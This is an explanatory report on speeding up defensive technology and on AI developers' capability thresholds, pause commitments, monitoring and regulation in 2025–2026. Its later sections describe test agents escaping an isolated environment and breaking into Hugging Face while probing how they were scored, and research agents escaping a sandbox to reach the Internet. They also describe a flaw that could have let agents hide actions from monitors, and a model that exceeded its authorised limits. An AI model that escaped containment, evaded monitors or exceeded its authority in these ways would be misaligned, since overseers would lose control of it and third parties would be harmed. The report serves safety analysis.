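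His preferred estimate is that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If extinction is impossible, faster science remains worthwhile unless the new dangers kill more than about an extra 0.15% of the population every year, permanently. With eight billion people, that is 12 million extra deaths a year, more than one and a half times the yearly toll of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament expected far less harm.

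They did expect the danger from engineered pathogens to grow. The table gives median forecasts of the chance that a pandemic kills more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period.

| Cause | Group | By 2030 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | Experts | 1.22% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 4% |
| Other pathogen | Experts | 1% | 8.14% |
| Other pathogen | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 3.62% |

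The possibility of extinction can change whether faster science is beneficial. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times that implied by the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, faster science is harmful under the experts' figures if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present wellbeing. Under the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more for faster science to be harmful.

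Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Their record on ordinary questions is a reason to do so, but the tournament's later results suggest that such a record is little help in judging who is right on existential risk. His calculation therefore clarifies the consequences of the disagreement but does not resolve it.

Clancy's main estimates and the growth model both concern speeding up technology in general, but a funder can usually be more selective. Funding vaccines or air filtration provides some of the same health benefits with less risk of helping an attacker, which makes it attractive under either group's forecasts. The economic results matter more for general policies, such as larger budgets for all of science, where nobody can choose in advance what researchers will discover.

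### Objections to the approach

In 1955 John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb, doubted that anyone could separate "the lions from the lambs". He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any attempt to divide them would break down within a decade. Attackers and defenders use the same tools to search for software flaws, which supports his view. Clancy replies that even several years of separation could be valuable if the dangerous period is short. Many defences, such as respirators and offline backups, also give attackers almost no help. *Beyond Defensive Technology* examines whether designers could go further and build technologies that work only when used for defence. This seems possible for a lock or a filter, but much harder for general knowledge.

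It is also hard to foresee what a technology will do. Hiram Maxim, who invented an early machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces reflect radio waves. Military censors saw no harm in publishing his work, and American engineers later used it to design stealth aircraft. Even a protective device can move danger elsewhere. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post about Sandbrink and colleagues' paper, gives the example of large cars, which protect their own passengers but endanger people in smaller ones. Missile defence is a more serious example.

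Sandberg concedes that such predictions are often unreliable, but thinks some are fairly easy. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than a chemical one, because nuclear reactions release much more energy. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. The best candidates for extra funding are therefore simple defences that act directly on a known danger. A general-purpose technology such as AI is a poor candidate because its indirect effects are hard to trace.

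Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive acceleration because some technologies, including biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against. An attacker can choose the field with the weakest defence, so even great success in computer security would not help against a pathogen. If each of five fields independently has a 90% chance of getting an adequate defence in time, the chance that all five do is 59% (0.9^5).

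This is a strong objection to relying on defence alone. It is weaker against differential technology development as Bostrom and Sandbrink's group describe it, because their version also includes delaying the most dangerous work. Where a good defence looks unlikely, as with mirror bacteria, safety has to come mainly from delay or relinquishment. Where defence is feasible, it is usually cheaper and easier to agree on than either. Barnett and Scher would still say that a good defence against superintelligence is unlikely, and if they are right about its dangers, better defences against other technologies would not be enough.

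### What people have funded and built

Sandberg's clearest example of the approach is encryption that resists quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the encryption that protects communications today. NIST, the American standards agency, began asking for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024, before anyone had publicly shown a quantum computer that could break the existing encryption. By late 2025, Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used quantum-resistant encryption. Adoption was quick because a few companies control the main browsers and update them automatically. The defence is still late for some secrets, since a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them once such a computer exists.

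Other defences have received money more recently. In October 2025 the nonprofit that controls OpenAI pledged $25 billion, without a fixed timetable, to cure diseases and make society more resilient to AI. The next month OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a company that develops defences against biological threats. Project Glasswing and the new American rules on screening DNA orders also help defences arrive sooner.

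Governments have sometimes cut funding for defences. In 2025, the US health department began to wind down mRNA vaccine projects worth more than 30 times OpenAI's investment round in Red Queen Bio. Private funders can start many defences, as Sandberg hopes, but they are unlikely to pay for vaccinating billions of people or replacing old equipment in every hospital. Steps like these are the slowest in most of the cases so far, and they usually depend on governments.

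## AI developers' promise to have safeguards ready before dangerous capabilities

Governments pay for most of the slow steps in defence, but AI developers are usually the first to learn that a model can do something dangerous, because they test it before anyone else can use it. Several developers have published policies in which they name dangerous abilities and promise to have particular safeguards ready when a model acquires them. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Both policies are voluntary, and the companies have since rewritten them. In 2026 an AI model reached the highest level in one of these policies for the first time.

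### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards must be in place.

1. The developer names a danger and describes the ability that would make it serious, such as helping a novice to make a known pathogen.
2. It tests new models for that ability.
3. It decides whether a model has reached the threshold. If the tests can't settle the question, a cautious developer assumes that it has.
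4. It puts the matching safeguards in place before it trains the model further or releases it.

The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and has two thresholds, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could open up unprecedented ones. The table paraphrases the definitions for the three dangers OpenAI tracks.

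| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help |
| Cyber attacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes AI progress about five times as fast for several months |

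Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Such a model could do damage without being released, for instance if thieves copied its weights or it acted against instructions.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. The company had said when it would need its strongest safeguards, but not what they were.

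Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with new ones that could do far more damage. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model, places it at CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic both sets these thresholds and decides whether its own products have crossed them. In its May update, the company revised the CB-2 threshold to "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it judged that another new model, Claude Mythos 5, had not crossed the revised threshold, though it said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The revision may well have been an improvement, but outsiders have little way to tell. Anthropic has partly addressed this conflict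 of interest. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, has been able to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

Small differences in wording can also greatly change when a threshold is met. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the speed of AI progress. In April 2026 it clarified that progress means the overall improvement in what AI systems can do, and that doubling its researchers' productivity would not count. Researchers could become twice as productive without AI progress doubling in speed, for example if their work were still limited by the same supply of chips.

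### What the tests can miss

This procedure depends on the tests. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several shortcomings. One round of tests was three days late. Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts, and such omissions can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic thought the risk from these lapses was very small, and nothing suggests otherwise.

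The same review lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. But if a model crosses a threshold at a random moment between tests, the crossing will now go unnoticed for three months on average, compared with six weeks under the old schedule.

The first version of the policy tried to solve this problem with a safety margin. If a model passed the tests, even a model trained with six times as much effective computing power was supposed to be below the threshold. This would have given Anthropic time to prepare safeguards before it built a dangerous model. But in 2024 Anthropic admitted that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Without a reliable margin, a developer finds out about a capability only after building a model that has it, so it can have safeguards ready before release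 but not before the capability exists.

Showing that a model is below a threshold has become harder too. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that this judgement was "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, which it had committed to do only for models that crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle doubt and much less disruptive than stopping.

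### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to include a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which the company maintained when it updated the policy in October 2024. The May 2025 edition allowed a release if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if it had passed one and the company had put the stronger safeguards in place and checked that the model needed no further safeguards.

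Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment to pause. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised to publish safety goals and regular reports estimating the risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while its competitors raced ahead. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but it did not restore the commitment to do so.

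The company abandoned the commitment at about the time it might have started to matter. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that the change showed methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that without a fixed line, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm.

Some arithmetic supports Kaplan's argument. If five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 9.6% (1 − 0.98^5). If one company stops, the risk falls only to 7.8%, and that company bears all the losses from stopping. The reduction is even smaller if the company that stops is the most careful one.

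| Situation | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Four companies at 2% and a careful one at 1% | 8.7% |
| The careful company stops | 7.8% |
| The careful company stops, and its staff and customers push the others up to 2.3% | 8.9% |
| All five stop | 0% |

In the third row, the pause makes everyone slightly less safe, which is what Anthropic says it fears. But the model assumes that other companies do not slow down when a leading company stops. They might slow down, because companies copy each other's methods and compete to match each other's releases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, a leader that stopped would reduce its rivals' risk as well as its own, and the case for a lone pause would be stronger than it appears in the table. Nobody has measured whether this benefit would outweigh the loss of safety in the third row.

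### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The AI agents in the test, programs that use a model to act on their own over many steps, were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. They got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. In an investigation published in August, METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

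Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI established on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI's safeguards for public releases could not have helped, because the break-in happened during testing and involved an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not been monitoring every run in which models used tools. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, such as its largest training runs and the models its own staff used. This was a reasonable use of limited resources, but it left the testing where the break-in happened unmonitored.

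OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. Automated detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the run. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A competitor that skipped it could do the same work with about a sixth less computing power (0.2 ÷ 1.2).

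Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models got into real organisations' systems during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Many of these cases may have been trivial, but their number makes it hard to dismiss the July break-in as a freak accident.

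### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

While OpenAI was still dealing with the break-in, it tested Astra, a new model that had not been involved. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. Previous models had reached only the High level.

OpenAI then did roughly what its framework requires. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could act through other software. It also arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. A significant number of projects were still on hold 11 days later because the secure systems they needed were not ready.

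OpenAI recognised the danger promptly and accepted delays, but it was building the safeguards after it had built the model, partly because of the gap that critics had noticed in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, when its models were approaching or reaching levels that it had mostly defined in 2023. OpenAI had had 16 months since the last revision to decide what a Critical model would need.

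On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, the first it had placed at that level. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. A limited set of organisations got access first, with paying customers to follow within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers.

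This staged release resembles the head start that Anthropic gave defenders with Mythos Preview in April, and it works only while the company can tell defenders from attackers. OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-6 Cyber, a model made specifically to find and exploit flaws, which it released to vetted customers on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped to produce working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers. OpenAI also said that it was seeing more attempts to misuse its models and to copy them by training other models on their output.

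### The pauses of 2026

The events of the summer led to the first substantial pauses in the history of these policies.

| When | What the company paused or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI: research runs in which its best models could execute code or reach the Internet | Until each run met new controls |
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | Two weeks |
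| August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic: some higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models, and most other work with them | 11 days |
| October | OpenAI: the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back in mid-November |
| November | Anthropic: early training of its next model | About six weeks |

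Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting it according to the score. This can teach the model to pursue a high score by unintended means, which is one reason OpenAI chose to halt reinforcement learning.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the Internet. OpenAI contained the incident, strengthened the environment, and then set teams of its own agents to break out of it. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live Internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It reported finding no easy route to the Internet that agents could have used without its monitors noticing.

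These pauses let OpenAI find and repair, in 11 days, weaknesses that it would otherwise have carried into further training, but they left little time for anyone outside the company to check the work. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a pilot review they had done earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, and that the two organisations had not verified this.

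OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned product, because of a test result. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now also requires "safety cases", structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to move to the next stage.

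Anthropic's delay in November was the only entry in the table that the company described as purely preventive. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it also paused the general release of new advanced models. It planned to use the time to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its model weights from theft. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier and was worth about $1.3 trillion, so its investors had a lot to lose from what Amodei called "costly delays". The company had not promised this limited pause, and in February it had said that it would not promise to pause alone.

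### Can the companies slow down together?

Amodei's own answer to the problem of the lone pause was to ask everyone to slow down. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared legislators to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree so slow that it takes him a day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. After the summer's incidents he went further. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed three steps:

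- Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of their own employees.
- Democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of AI development.
- The United States would seek agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies needed to pace the development of frontier AI and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" without committing his company to anything. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. President Trump rejected the idea of guardrails and said later in the month that the United States would not slow down.

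In November both companies published more detailed proposals. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to build its own successors, and some control over the overall pace of AI development. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks it can be built safely. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that society should limit how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities.

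Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* compares proposals from Amodei and OpenAI. Under both, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing certain thresholds. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed testers to be able to block a model. OpenAI would rely on an agreement between the companies, and has not said who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI says a common standard matters because its September pause was costly and a company that slows down alone can't tell whether its competitors are doing the same.

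An agreement of this kind needs a measure of capability that every company can apply. OpenAI suggests perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next words the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower values. A company can track perplexity throughout training, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure danger, since two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they attack computers.

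In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the AI companies, supports most of Amodei's proposals but doubts that they would bind a company that wanted to evade them. The leading developers already test their models and use outside testers, so a law requiring tests would change little unless a bad result had consequences. A careless company could also write a risk report that met the formal requirements and revealed nothing. He reports that the embedded evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

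Anthropic's voluntary measures also fall well short of what Amodei wants the law to require. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successor, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. This is consistent with his argument about competition, but it also suggests how much the company thinks it can do for safety on its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to publish a fuller policy in January on the pace of development.

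### What the law requires

Some safety practices are now required by law. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a millionth of Anthropic's market value. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

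The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover, and it can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

Under the American laws, a company can be punished for breaking a promise that was once voluntary, but it still writes the promise itself. A developer that finds its framework too demanding can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Companies can also keep separate documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to show how its practices match the Californian and European rules. In it, the company says that it still uses its older policy for its own approach and that the two documents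 may define catastrophic risk differently. This can be innocent, since a company may want to do more than the law requires. Mowshowitz, who makes the same observation about Anthropic, takes it as evidence that a company will write one version for the law and another that it intends to follow.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Meta and xAI had made no comparable commitment after Amodei's essay until they signed the accord.

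Rules that begin to apply when a company releases a model would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei's November proposals would therefore extend risk assessments to models that developers use only internally.

### How often did safeguards come first?

Whether developers kept this promise depends on whether the safeguards had to be ready before the public could use a model or before the model existed. The table covers the main cases from 2025 and 2026 in which a developer thought or found out that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability.

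| Case | In place before general release? | In place before the company had the capability? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High level for biology, 2025 | Yes | Partly; OpenAI published its plans as its models approached the level |
| Claude Opus 4, biology, May 2025 | Yes, as a precaution | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview, cyber, April 2026 | Yes; Anthropic withheld it from general release | Unclear |
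| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Not released | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber, August 2026 | Yes, according to OpenAI | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, exceeding its authority, September 2026 | Yes; OpenAI held it back | No |

By the first standard, the developers kept their promise in all five cases where it applied, which is a better record than for nuclear weapons or the screening of DNA orders. But this finding relies mostly on the companies' own judgement that their safeguards were good enough, and it covers two companies that take more care over safeguards than some of their competitors. If a single developer released the weights of a similar model without safeguards, much of the benefit would be lost.

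No developer has clearly met the second standard. This matters more as models become able to do harm without an outside attacker, because the danger can then begin before release. A developer that waits for test results before strengthening its security will always be late by this standard, because it has to build the model to test it. The alternative is to apply strict safeguards to every large training run, regardless of the model's expected capabilities. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Since the Hugging Face incident, it has considered it responsible to train its most advanced models only without live Internet access, and it regularly has its strongest models look for ways to escape.
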